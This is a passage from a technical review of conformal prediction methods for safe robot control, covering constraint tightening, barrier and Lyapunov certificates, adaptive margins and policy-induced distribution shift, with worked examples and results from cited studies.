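Xu and colleagues certify only the step that the controller executes. They train a neural network in advance to choose the inputs that MPC would otherwise calculate during operation. In a stress test using a detailed building simulation, tightening the constraints eliminated temperature violations for two versions of this network and cut them by 99.4% for ordinary MPC. They then used separate test data to calculate a lower bound on the probability that an executed step respects all limits. Training the model and the controller together raised the median of this bound from 0 to 0.814,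 which would still allow a violation in almost one step out of five.

Vogel and colleagues calibrate on whole runs to compute a single region for a run's errors. The 10% allowance therefore covers the entire run, and the risk doesn't add up each time the controller replans. They tested this on an inverted pendulum over 100 steps, with a planning horizon of 20. They used 250 recorded disturbance sequences to estimate the shape of the errors and 500 for calibration. In 1,000 new runs with noisy measurements, 92.3% of error sequences stayed inside the region. A higher share of runs, 99%, kept all limits because the target position was well inside them. A region based on Chebyshev's inequality and a union bound also works for any distribution, but it would have needed a radius of 49 standard deviations.

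*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* calibrates on whole planning problems. The calibration set is 100 random maps, each with five obstacles, a start and a goal. For each map, a standard planner finds ten routes using the approximate model. The score is the largest distance between the planned and actual states on any of the ten. On a new map, the planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by the conformal threshold. Scoring the worst route matters because the planner will take a different route once the obstacles are larger, though the ten samples only approximate the worst of all possible routes.

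For a simulated quadrotor with a learned model, every plan returned at the 90% level succeeded, compared with about 55% for ordinary planning on the same maps. But at higher levels, the planner found plans for fewer maps. The guarantee averages over all maps, including those without a plan. If the planner found a plan for only half the maps at the 90% level, up to 20% of those plans could fail without violating the guarantee.

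When the model keeps learning, neither kind of calibration set stays representative. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, adapt the margin online in MPC for a simulated quadcopter. The outcome of a P-step prediction is known only after P steps, so they keep P separate thresholds and use them in turn. Each threshold's last outcome is then available before the threshold is used again. This removes the feedback delay that causes long runs of misses in ordinary ACI, but each threshold is updated from only one outcome in P. As in ACI, the guarantee holds only for the long-run average. They also assume recursive feasibility under the changing margins without proving it.

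### Switching to a fallback

Sometimes it's safer to stop using the learned model than to widen its intervals. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian. The car's own dynamics are known, and an ensemble of ten small networks predicts where the pedestrian will go. Conformal prediction, calibrated on normal behaviour, sets a threshold on the networks' disagreement. The car plans around the average prediction while disagreement stays below the threshold, but if it rises above, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a stated maximum speed.

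Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each method. In the abnormal case, the pedestrian suddenly ran at the car to force a collision. Their controller never hit the pedestrian, but one that always relied on the ensemble did. When the pedestrian behaved normally, their controller got past in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the ensemble alone. A controller that always planned for the worst case was safe but consistently failed to reach its goal.

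The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, because the calibration set contains only normal behaviour. The detector raised false alarms 4.4% of the time, close to the intended 4%. It detected 91.3% of abnormal behaviour, but no theorem guarantees that rate, since networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The fallback also has to begin while the car can still stop or steer clear, so a late alarm may leave the car without a safe plan.

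False alarms also accumulate over time. Contreras and colleagues applied the detector to Trajectron++, a larger prediction model, and counted a whole trajectory as abnormal if any of its time steps exceeded the threshold. This turned an error rate of about 4% per time step into 13.9% per normal trajectory.

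## How do the intervals enter safety filters and stability proofs?

Constraint tightening needs a controller that plans, but many robots have a hand-tuned controller, or one trained by trial and error, with no constraints in it. A safety filter can protect such a robot by checking every proposed input and changing it only when it would be unsafe. Filters commonly use a control barrier function, which sets a condition that each input must satisfy, and the prediction interval adds a margin to that condition.

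### A barrier condition with a margin

A control barrier function (CBF) h assigns each state a number that is non-negative when the state is safe. For the drift with its limit of 2.0, a natural choice is h(x) = 2.0 − x, the distance left to the limit. The filter accepts an input only if

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x(k)),

where γ is above 0 and at most 1. The robot may therefore use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining distance in one step. With γ = 1 it may go straight to the limit, while a smaller γ makes it slow down on the way. The function h counts as a CBF only if every safe state has an available input that satisfies the condition.

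Suppose x = 1.5 and γ = 0.4. The remaining distance is 0.5, of which 0.3 must be left after the step, so the next drift may be at most 1.7. The model predicts 1.8 + u. If the model were exact, any u up to −0.1 would be allowed. With the 90% interval of ± 0.10, the upper end of the interval must be at most 1.7, so u ≤ −0.2. If the main controller proposes 0, the filter applies −0.2, the nearest permitted input. If it proposes −0.3, the filter doesn't change it.

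For other barrier functions, the engineer has to convert the state error into an error in h. If h changes by at most L_h per unit change in the state, a margin of L_h·C is enough. Scoring the error in h directly often gives a tighter margin, because it ignores errors that don't affect safety, such as a position error parallel to a wall.

The value of γ also determines how large a miss must be to carry the robot past the limit. If the main controller keeps pushing towards the limit and the model is exact, the robot settles at a distance of C/γ from the limit, here 0.10/0.4 = 0.25. Any residual above 0.10 is a miss, but from this position a residual must exceed 0.25 to cause a violation. With γ = 1, the robot settles 0.10 from the limit, so every miss in that direction is a violation.

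### From one step to a whole run

If the condition holds at every step, then h(x(k)) ≥ (1 − γ)ᵏh(x(0)), so a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The proof assumes that every residual stays within its interval, and the chance that at least one falls outside grows over the run.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, avoid this accumulation by giving each calibration run a single score, its largest model error. They work in continuous time, where the learned model f̂ predicts how fast the state changes. Their filter requires

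(∂h/∂x)·f̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∂h/∂x‖·q,

where ∂h/∂x is the gradient of h and q is the conformal threshold on the scores. In continuous time, γ is a rate and can exceed 1. The theorem states that a run starting in the safe set stays there for the whole horizon T with probability at least 1 − α. To prove it, they consider a run whose model error never exceeds q. The error can then never lower h faster than the margin allows, so h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt) up to time T. At most a fraction α of runs fall outside this case.

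The theorem assumes that the true dynamics are smooth enough to have a solution up to T, that some input satisfies the tightened condition at every state, and that the engineer has noise-free records of the state's rate of change. It also assumes that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, which is a strong assumption because the filter uses q to choose inputs in the new run, while the inputs in the calibration runs were chosen without it.

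In one test, a car follows another that travels at 15 m/s and has to keep a gap of at least one second's travel. The threshold q = 0.102 gives a margin of 0.144, which with γ = 2 makes the car settle about 7 cm further back. By the same inequality, a car using an ordinary filter with no margin can fall at most 7 cm short of the required gap while the model error stays below q. The violations that Hsu and Tsukamoto show for the ordinary filter are therefore real but minor.

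### Lyapunov functions

A safe robot may still wander within its limits, so stability also requires its state to approach a target. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl above its lowest point. If the controller always makes V fall at a rate of at least cV, where c > 0, then V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−ct). With c = 0.5 per second, V falls to at most about 8% of its starting value after five seconds.

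With a learned model, Hsu and Tsukamoto require V to fall faster than this by ‖∂V/∂x‖·q. The same argument then shows that V stays below the decaying curve up to time T with probability at least 1 − α. They tested both kinds of certificate in simulation, with models fitted by selecting terms from a library of simple functions.

| System | Certificate | Horizon | Target | Threshold q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
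| Inverted pendulum | Lyapunov function | 5 s | 90% | 0.196 |
| Car following another | Barrier function | 5 s | 95% | 0.102 |
| Car steering round an obstacle | Barrier function, neural network | 10 s | 90% | 0.554 |
| Cart-pole | Lyapunov function, neural network | 5 s | 95% | 0.144 |

In all four tests, the controller with the margin met its guarantee in the plotted runs and the controller without it did not. The paper gives plots instead of failure counts, and it compares the method only with a controller that has no margin. The tests therefore show that a margin helps, but not that the conformal threshold gives the right size.

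The Lyapunov condition cannot hold all the way to the target. As the state approaches the target, V shrinks with the square of the distance, but the margin shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Near the target, the controller therefore has to drive the state inwards from every side at a speed of about q or more, however small the distance, and no continuous control law can do that at the target itself. This matches the physics, since an unmodelled force can hold a robot slightly away from its target.

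Hsu and Tsukamoto offer a weaker result for such cases. They let the condition fail by an amount ρ, record the largest failure in each of a second set of runs, and compute a conformal threshold ρ̄ from these values. V then stays below V(x(0))e^(−ct) + ρ̄(1 − e^(−ct))/c, so the state ends up near the target but not necessarily at it. The probability that this bound fails is at most the sum of the two miscoverage levels.

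### Contraction: following a moving reference

A Lyapunov function measures the distance to a fixed target. A robot that follows a planned path needs a measure of the distance between its planned and real trajectories, which a contraction metric provides. The metric is a matrix M(x) that weights directions differently at each state. It is chosen so that a suitable controller makes any two trajectories of the exact model converge at a rate λ. The correction rule for the drift had the same effect because it halved any deviation at every step.

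*Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2025) starts from a known model in which the input enters linearly, plus an unknown disturbance that may depend on state and input. A neural network predicts the disturbance, and the controller cancels as much of the predicted disturbance as its actuators allow. A run's score is the largest disturbance left over. This remainder includes the network's error, the effect of using the previous input in the prediction, and any part of the disturbance the actuators can't cancel.

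With s for the conformal threshold, d(t) for the distance from the planned path and m̄ for an upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, the theorem gives

d(t) ≤ d(0)e^(−λt) + (1 − e^(−λt))·√m̄·s/λ

throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α. A robot that starts within √m̄·s/λ of its path therefore stays within that distance. Wei and colleagues shrink the planner's limits by this tube, much as in constraint tightening. The result requires a valid metric, exchangeable runs and a measurement of the disturbance in every calibration run.

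The first test used a simulated system with three state variables, with 1,260 runs for training and 540 for calibration. With a 95% target, 96.7% of 245 test runs stayed inside the tube. Most runs left it when the controller did not subtract the predicted disturbance. In a second test, a planar aircraft flew around elliptical obstacles, and all ten runs stayed inside the tube. Ten runs are weak evidence, because a tube that held only 75% of runs would still contain all ten about 6% of the time.

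Shrinking the limits also changes the paths the planner chooses, and therefore the runs. Wei and colleagues suggest using half the calibration runs to shrink the limits and the other half to calibrate again under the new plans. They don't discuss what to do if the second calibration gives a wider tube than the one the planner used.

### When no input satisfies the condition

The motor can't apply an input below −0.5, so at the limit x = 2.0, full braking gives a prediction of 1.2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.90. With a margin of 0.10, the worst case is exactly 2.0, so the condition just holds. With the 98% margin of 0.15, the worst case is 2.05, so no input satisfies the condition at the limit for any value of γ, and h(x) = 2.0 − x is no longer a valid barrier function.

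With γ = 0.4 and a margin of 0.15, no input satisfies the safety condition above x = 1.92, even though the robot has not yet reached the limit. At x = 1.95, for example, the condition requires the next state to be at most 1.97, but full braking leads to 1.99 at worst. The robot is still safe for one more step but may not be after two.

The sound remedy is to choose a smaller safe set in advance. With h(x) = 1.75 − x, full braking keeps the worst case at or below 1.75 from every permitted state. Such a set is easy to find when there is only one variable, but hard to find for a quadrotor. Hsu and Tsukamoto's definition requires that a suitable input exist at every state for every threshold that calibration might return. A motor with limited force can't meet this requirement if the threshold can be arbitrarily large.

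During operation, a filter can instead apply the input that violates the condition least. If the shortfall never exceeds ρ̄, Hsu and Tsukamoto's lower bound on h becomes h(x(0))e^(−γt) − ρ̄(1 − e^(−γt))/γ. With h(x(0)) = 1, γ = 2 per second and ρ̄ = 0.1, the bound stays positive for the first 1.5 seconds and then falls towards −0.05. It therefore shows safety only during that time, but it still limits how far the system can stray outside the safe set. If a run starts on the edge of the safe set, the bound gives no guarantee of safety.

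### Margins that adapt during operation

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) adds a margin, updated online, to a barrier condition. The conformal score is the difference between the predicted and actual values of the barrier expression, and adaptive conformal inference (ACI) sets the level. In simulations with up to 30 robots, the ordinary barrier condition led to collisions, but the condition with the margin did not.

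The paper gives two guarantees. One theorem states that the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − α at each step. Its proof uses the ordinary conformal guarantee, which requires exchangeable errors, but Zhou and colleagues adopted ACI because the errors are not exchangeable. ACI instead supports their other result, a bound on the average over many steps. They average over the planning horizon, which was eight steps in most of the simulations, and at a 95% target the formula then guarantees an average of less than 82.5%.

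The average number of misses does not support a claim about each step, because misses can cluster near obstacles. It also does not limit the number of violations, because one miss can lead to several unsafe steps without any further miss. For example, if a miss takes the robot to h = −0.10, the condition with γ = 0.4 only requires the next value to be at least −0.06, which is still unsafe.

ACI also makes the feasibility problem worse. After a series of misses, its intervals become infinite. No input satisfies a condition with an infinite margin, so the filter cannot return one when the model has been predicting poorly.

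A successor from September 2026, *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, combines ACI with conformalized quantile regression (CQR) to get a less cautious margin that varies with the state. In its tests, a mobile robot and a planar quadrotor had to move past an obstacle. The tests used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, with 100 runs for each kind of noise. Each cell below gives the share of runs that finished safely and the lowest h across the runs.

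| System and noise | No margin | Symmetric ACI margin | Quantile margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot, uniform | 0%, −0.026 | 100%, 0.027 | 100%, 0.008 |
| Mobile robot, Gaussian | 0%, −0.128 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.006 |
| Mobile robot, changing | 0%, −0.088 | 100%, 0.028 | 100%, 0.012 |
| Quadrotor, uniform | 45%, −0.056 | 100%, 0.102 | 100%, 0.054 |
| Quadrotor, Gaussian | 41%, −0.054 | 100%, 0.086 | 100%, 0.057 |
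| Quadrotor, changing | 40%, −0.048 | 100%, 0.104 | 100%, 0.042 |

Neither margin allowed a violation, and the quantile margin let both robots pass closer. For the mobile robot, h is the squared distance from the centre of an obstacle of radius 1, minus 1. Its closest passes were therefore 0.3% to 0.6% of the radius from the obstacle's surface with the quantile margin and 1.3% to 1.6% with the symmetric margin. The paper describes this as better task efficiency but reports no task times.

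The interval may be less cautious because of how it is constructed. Let F be the predicted slack in the barrier condition and F* the actual slack. The quantile models learn the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the absolute error |F* − F|, and the method adds both to F to form the interval. An absolute error is never negative, so before the conformal correction the lower bound lies above the prediction, even though the actual slack can easily lie below the prediction. Enforcing the barrier condition with this uncorrected bound is therefore less strict than using the prediction with no margin.

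The correction restores the coverage but leaves the interval asymmetric about F. Suppose the signed errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The two quantiles are 0.03 and 2.24, and the correction needed for 95% coverage is 1.68. The final interval runs from F − 1.64 to F + 3.92, compared with F ± 1.96 for the symmetric interval. It is 42% wider overall, but its lower margin is 16% smaller because nearly all of the allowed 5% of misses fall below the interval, on the dangerous side. A one-sided score would give the same lower margin without any quantile models.

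The safety margin also adapts to the state in the wrong direction, shrinking slightly where the model is worst. The margin is the correction minus the lower quantile, and the lower quantile is larger where errors are larger. Fitting the quantiles to signed errors, as in standard CQR, would remove the problem.

### Three extensions from 2026

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) retrains a small network during flight to predict the residual, which is the part of the dynamics that the physics model leaves out, and adds a weighted conformal margin that gives recent errors more weight. Calculating the network's error requires the true rate of change of the state. No sensor on the drone measures this, so the method estimates it by dividing the change between two readings by the time step. At 120 readings per second, an error of 1 cm/s in the change in velocity becomes an error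 of 1.2 m/s² in the estimated acceleration, so in flight the method smooths the estimates with a Kalman filter. The resulting interval covers the estimated residual, and covers the true residual only if the estimate is good.

The paper's alternative derives a bound from state prediction errors and limits on how fast the dynamics can change. This avoids estimating derivatives, but it requires Lipschitz constants that nobody knows exactly and is much more conservative. In simulations with one obstacle, the robot that learned online stayed 0.16 to 0.36 m from the obstacle on average with estimated derivatives, and 1.10 to 2.62 m with the Lipschitz bound. No run violated the safety limit, although the coverage target was only 60%, which illustrates that a barrier condition can keep a system safe even when many intervals miss the true value.

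Pan and colleagues also flew a 38 g quadrotor around two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind, with a 90% target and five trials per method. Two earlier adaptive filters violated the safety constraint 53% of the time. The best version of Neural Barriers reduced this to 0.38%, at an average distance of 0.16 m from the obstacles. A filter built on a worst-case bound reduced it further, to 0.06%, but kept the quadrotor 0.27 m away.

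*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ACI margin to filter every exploratory input of robots that learn by trial and error. The learned model is linear in the input, which cuts the filter's optimisation time from about 3 milliseconds to 0.4. With α = 0.02, 100% of simulated cart-pole experiments and 98% of quadrotor experiments stayed safe throughout training, compared with 19% and 0% with the barrier condition alone. The 98% matches 1 − α by coincidence, because α refers to misses per step and each experiment has many steps.

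Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, begin from the view that a controller for an unknown, changing system often can't rule out violations, so it should limit how frequent and how severe they are. Ordinary ACI responds identically to a near miss and a crash. Their rule replaces the miss indicator with

err(t)·(1 + β·cost),

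where the cost is zero in the safe set and rises to 1 with the severity of the violation. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and β = 4, a harmless miss lowers the level by 0.045, as before, while a miss that leads to a violation of cost 0.5 lowers it by 0.145.

Wu and colleagues require the predicted next value of h to be at least as large as the margin, whatever the current value is. Every violation is then also a miss, which conditions with γ below 1 do not guarantee, so the long-run limit on misses also limits violations. This holds only for steps at which some input satisfies the constraint. The required margin is largest after severe violations, and a robot already outside the safe set may have no input that meets it.

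## What happens when the controller changes the data it was calibrated on?

Adding a prediction interval to a controller changes the inputs it applies. The system then visits other states, where the model may be more or less accurate than on the calibration data, so the interval may lose its stated coverage. This is called policy-induced shift because the controller causes it, unlike a shift caused by tyre wear or a wet floor. Recalibrating on new data changes the interval, and therefore the controller, again.

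Suppose the warehouse robot's position errors are Gaussian, with σ = 1 cm in normal driving and 5 cm under hard braking, when its wheels slip. The calibration data comes from a controller that kept no margin and braked hard in only 40 of 1,000 steps, which gives a 90% interval of ± 1.8 cm. The new controller stays that much farther from the pillar. To do so, it brakes hard in 30% of steps, and coverage falls to 73%. Recalibrating on the new data widens the interval to ± 4.8 cm. If the wider margin makes the robot brake hard in half of all steps, coverage falls again, from 90% to 83%.

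*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that the margin can even cause the accident it should prevent. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction of the input's effect wrong. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which actually raises x, and every run is safe. The 90% threshold on a run's largest model error is 1.34.

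A barrier filter with this margin applies an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x to push x away from zero. These inputs actually push x down, and every run breaks the limit within two time units. Without the margin, the same filter would have kept every run safe. An engineer would probably reject this model because its errors are always at least twice the size of the input, but the calibration procedure itself gives no warning.

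### Reweighting for a new policy

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how far coverage can fall when actions change. They used a world model (a dynamics model learned from images) and 192 recorded transitions of a Franka robot arm. Calibration data came mostly from small movements and test data mostly from large ones, on which the model's errors were larger. At the strongest setting of this shift, the nominal 90% intervals covered 55.0% of outcomes. Weighted conformal prediction raised coverage to 91.0% with the exact density ratio and 90.9% with a ratio learned by a classifier.

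When the controller changes, the density ratio is how much more often the new controller visits a state, multiplied by how much more often it chooses a given input there. Engineers can calculate the second factor if they know the probability that each controller chooses that input. They have to estimate the first because it also depends on the real dynamics. They can use states recorded under the new controller, or methods from off-policy learning that, as Mittal and Gupta note, estimate this factor directly and can work from data recorded under the old controller.

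The robot arm test was much easier than a real change of controller, because the ratio depended only on the size of the movement, and the calibration and test samples came from the same 192 transitions. Even so, weighting the 500 calibration errors reduced their effective sample size to 73, and capping the weights at 5 lowered coverage to 83.8%. Reweighting also assumes that the new policy is fixed, but the policy changes again if the controller plans with the reweighted interval.

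### Why planners choose inputs with underestimated errors

A planner can lose coverage even if it keeps visiting the same states. Suppose it compares 20 plans that all pass the pillar at the same real distance, and the model's errors for them are independent. For each plan, there is a 90% chance that the model overestimates the distance by no more than the margin. The planner picks the plan with the largest predicted distance, which is the one the model overestimates most. The margin is large enough for that plan only if it is large enough for all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With thousands of plans, the probability is practically zero.

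Real planners lose less than this, because similar plans have similar errors and real differences between plans also affect the choice. This form of model exploitation is an example of the optimizer's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes for data-driven decisions in general.

Prediction intervals can also lose coverage when an optimisation chooses the cases. In *Confidence on the Focal* (2024), an optimisation selected intensive-care patients by their predicted length of stay, subject to a budget. For the selected patients, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value less often than stated, and a method that calibrates for the selection restored the stated coverage. The main idea of such methods, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, is to compute the threshold only from cases that the same rule would have selected.

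Engineers could instead apply a union bound to the candidate plans. For 1,000 plans and a total miscoverage of 10%, each plan is allowed 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 prediction errors for calibration and a very wide interval. Calibrating on inputs that the planner chose avoids these requirements. But those choices depend on the margin, so the data become outdated as soon as the margin changes.

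### Updating the controller in episodes

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle the circular dependence between controller and calibration data by limiting how much the model errors can grow from one controller to the next. A run's score is its largest model error. In each episode, they collect runs under the current controller and compute a conformal threshold q from the runs' scores. The next episode's margin must be at least q + M, where M bounds how much a run's score can rise if the new controller replaces the old one from the same starting state. With confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, at least 1 − α of the next episode's runs then have scores within the margin.

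The difficulty is that M depends on the new controller, which depends on the new margin. One solution is to search numerically for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition. A faster one assumes that changing the margin changes any run's score by at most κ times as much. The new margin r then has to satisfy r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|, and the smallest solution is

r = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,
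r = (q − κ·r_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

The second formula requires κ < 1. Otherwise, widening the margin could increase the errors by at least as much, and no margin would be large enough.

Suppose a smaller margin lets the robot in the running example drive faster, which makes its errors larger. At a margin of r, it needs a threshold of 0.14 − 0.4r. Calibrating at a margin of 0.20 gives q = 0.06, but using 0.06 as the new margin would raise the required threshold to 0.116. With κ = 0.4, the first formula gives a margin of (0.06 + 0.08)/1.4 = 0.10, and the threshold required at that margin is also 0.10.

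κ is hard to find. It is the product of how sensitive a run's score is to the controller's inputs and how sensitive those inputs are to the margin. The calculated bound on the first sensitivity grows exponentially with the length of the run and requires Lipschitz constants for the true, unknown dynamics. Engineers can estimate this sensitivity from data, with some loss of confidence. The second sensitivity may not be finite. If a slightly larger margin makes a planner switch from passing the pillar on the left to passing it on the right, no finite κ bounds the change.

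The proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3. At κ = 0.3, which meets this condition, the final margin can still be off by ten times the error in estimating the threshold.

In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. The test used κ = 0.3, a 90% coverage target, and 20 episodes with 200 calibration runs each. Calibrating once gave 66.8% coverage, recalibrating in every episode without M gave 87.2%, and adding M gave 99.8%. Every run was safe under all three rules, so the extra margin improved coverage without any visible gain in safety. Part of the excess coverage comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes q the 198th smallest of 200 scores, while the exact binomial rule would use the 188th. In a separate pendulum test, calibrating once worked well.

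The update rule comes from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of other agents' behaviour. The controlled vehicle's dynamics are known in that study, and the interval surrounds the predicted path of another agent, such as a pedestrian who moves away from the car. A smaller interval lets the car pass closer, so the pedestrian swerves more. Recalibrating without M caused coverage to drop to nearly zero in the early episodes. With M, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target while the interval's radius shrank.

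In a second test with five other quadcopters, the radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m. No rule caused a collision. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters having learned to avoid collisions.

The inequality r ≥ q + M also applies to a learned dynamics model, but there the sensitivity measures how quickly the model's error changes with the state and input, rather than how strongly pedestrians react to the car. Unlike the planning method, the barrier method doesn't assume that the starting radius is large enough to be safe, so its first episode may be unsafe.

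### Finding a margin that reproduces itself

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also study predictions of other agents. They look for a fixed point, which is a constraint tightening that stays the same after recalibration on runs that use it. Their method first runs MPC with no tightening. It then computes new thresholds from those runs, moves the tightening 80% or 90% of the way towards them, and runs MPC again, repeating until the tightening barely changes.

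The iteration provably converges if the product of two constants is below 1. The first bounds how far the distribution of trajectories moves when the tightening changes, and the second bounds how far the threshold moves when that distribution changes. Binny and Dixit measure changes in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second constant may not exist, because a small change in the distribution can make the threshold jump. If 90% of errors are zero and 10% are 1 m, the 90% threshold is zero, but it rises to 1 m if the share of 1 m errors increases even slightly.

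The tests used simulated vehicles. Only one vehicle used intervals in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test. The miss rates below are calculated over individual predictions. Because each threshold has to cover the largest error in a run, these rates should be below the allowed level even without any shift.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (15% allowed), collisions, success | Three vehicles: misses (10% allowed), collisions, success |
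|---|---|---|
| No intervals | –, 43.0%, 57.0% | –, 35.2%, 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3%, 0.0%, 90.5% | 40.4%, 2.3%, 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4%, 0.5%, 96.5% | 11.0%, 1.0%, 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and retrained repeatedly | 4.1%, 1.5%, 97.0% | 7.1%, 0.0%, 97.0% |

The shift made the single calibration too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three. Repeated recalibration corrected most of both errors, though the intervals with three vehicles still missed slightly more often than allowed. When Binny and Dixit ran more iterations of the three-vehicle test, the intervals began to change again, so the apparent fixed point was unstable. Their safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, and the controller's margins may be too small before then.

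Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove an impossibility result that is not specific to control. It depends on L, a bound on how far the data distribution moves, in total variation, per unit of change in the deployed predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee coverage at the fixed point for every such system unless it returns the set of all possible outcomes. The proof uses two systems that respond almost identically to every predictor but settle at opposite fixed points.

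If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. If the process stops early with the predictor within ε of the fixed point, and the calibration data come from running that predictor, coverage at the fixed point is at most Lε below the target.

### Bounds that hold for any policy within a region

If the current state and input determine the distribution of the next state, a new controller changes how often each state-input pair occurs but not the error distribution at that pair. In *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this fact to bound errors in predictions of pedestrians. They divide the predictor's inputs, which include the car's planned speeds, into regions and calibrate each region separately, as LUCCa does.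 They then assume that the error distribution changes by at most L_R in total variation per unit of distance between predictor inputs.

In a region with diameter Δ, a new controller can therefore shift the distribution of errors by at most L_R·Δ in total variation. As with any such limit, the engineer compensates by raising the calibration level, here from 1 − α to 1 − α + L_R·Δ. With α = 0.1 and L_R = 0.1 per metre, that level reaches 1 when the region is 1 m across, so regions of that size or larger have no finite bound.

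This approach applies directly to a learned dynamics model, but it is impractical when there are many variables. Suppose there are ten variables, each with a range of 3 units, and L_R is 0.1 per unit. A region with sides of 0.3 has a diameter of 0.95, which is close to the limit, and covering the whole space takes ten billion such regions. The assumption also fails for errors that are deterministic and vary with the state, as in the CP-SLS-MPC tests.

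The bound applies to every input in a region, so it holds whichever of those inputs the planner selects. However, the planner may still be biased toward regions whose thresholds happen to be too low, especially thresholds computed from only a few calibration errors.

The plan determines its region, and therefore its bound, so Wang and colleagues plan in two loops. The inner loop optimises the plan with fixed bounds. The outer loop looks up the bounds for the new plan and returns the previous plan if the new one violates them. If the new plan satisfies its bounds and they are at least as large as before, that plan is final. Otherwise, the loops repeat until the cost improves by no more than a set tolerance.

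In a simulated road crossing with one, five or nine pedestrians, the method succeeded in at least 99.5% of 200 runs, compared with 92.5% to 97.0% for a planner using adaptive conformal prediction. The vehicle also drove faster, for example at 12.5 m/s instead of 9.6 m/s with one pedestrian. But planning took 105 to 117 milliseconds on average, slightly more than the 100-millisecond control period. With a second vehicle model, both planners succeeded in every run.

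### Staying close to a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do not put an interval around a prediction. They start with a policy π₀ whose risk is known to be acceptable and limit how far an optimised policy π may depart from it. Both policies are probability distributions over actions. The combined policy chooses an action a with probability proportional to

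min(π(a), β·π₀(a)).

A small β gives the safe policy and a large β the optimised one. Suppose the safe policy passes the pillar slowly 90% of the time and fast 10% of the time, while the optimised policy passes slowly 20% of the time and fast 80%. Each speed is weighted by the smaller of β times its probability under the safe policy and its probability under the optimised policy. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 for slow and 0.1 for fast, so the robot passes fast one time in three. If 1% of slow passes and 25% of fast ones violate a constraint, the total risk is 9%. A risk limit of 10% allows β to rise to 1.2, and the robot then passes fast 37.5% of the time.

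The true failure rates are unknown, so the method estimates the risk for each β by reweighting outcomes recorded under earlier policies. It also adds the worst possible loss for the unseen next case. Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk is underestimated, which is the selection problem again. The method therefore starts with the smallest β and stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most

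α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.145.

The guarantee assumes exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. None of the experiments controls a physical system. In a test on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, the uncontrolled policy soon produced infeasible sequences more than 80% of the time. The method limited this rate, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs because fewer trials were wasted on infeasible sequences.

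Regulating the policy directly is useful for robots, but two requirements make it hard to apply. Ordinary MPC is deterministic, so engineers would have to randomise its choice of input to obtain usable probability ratios. The guarantee also assumes a fixed distribution of situations, but a robot's earlier inputs change the states it reaches later. Treating a whole run as one action avoids this problem, but the ratios then multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps becomes almost 14,000.

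### What must the engineer know?

| Remedy | Required knowledge | Where the guarantee applies | How cautious it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Density ratio between the old and new policies | One fixed new policy | Wider intervals as the effective sample shrinks |
| Episodes with an added margin | Sensitivity κ | Each new episode | Very cautious if κ is overestimated |
| Fixed point | That the iteration converges | Only at the fixed point | Little extra caution, and possibly too little before convergence |
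| Region-wise bounds | How fast the error distribution changes | Any policy, in regions with enough data | A stricter threshold in every region |
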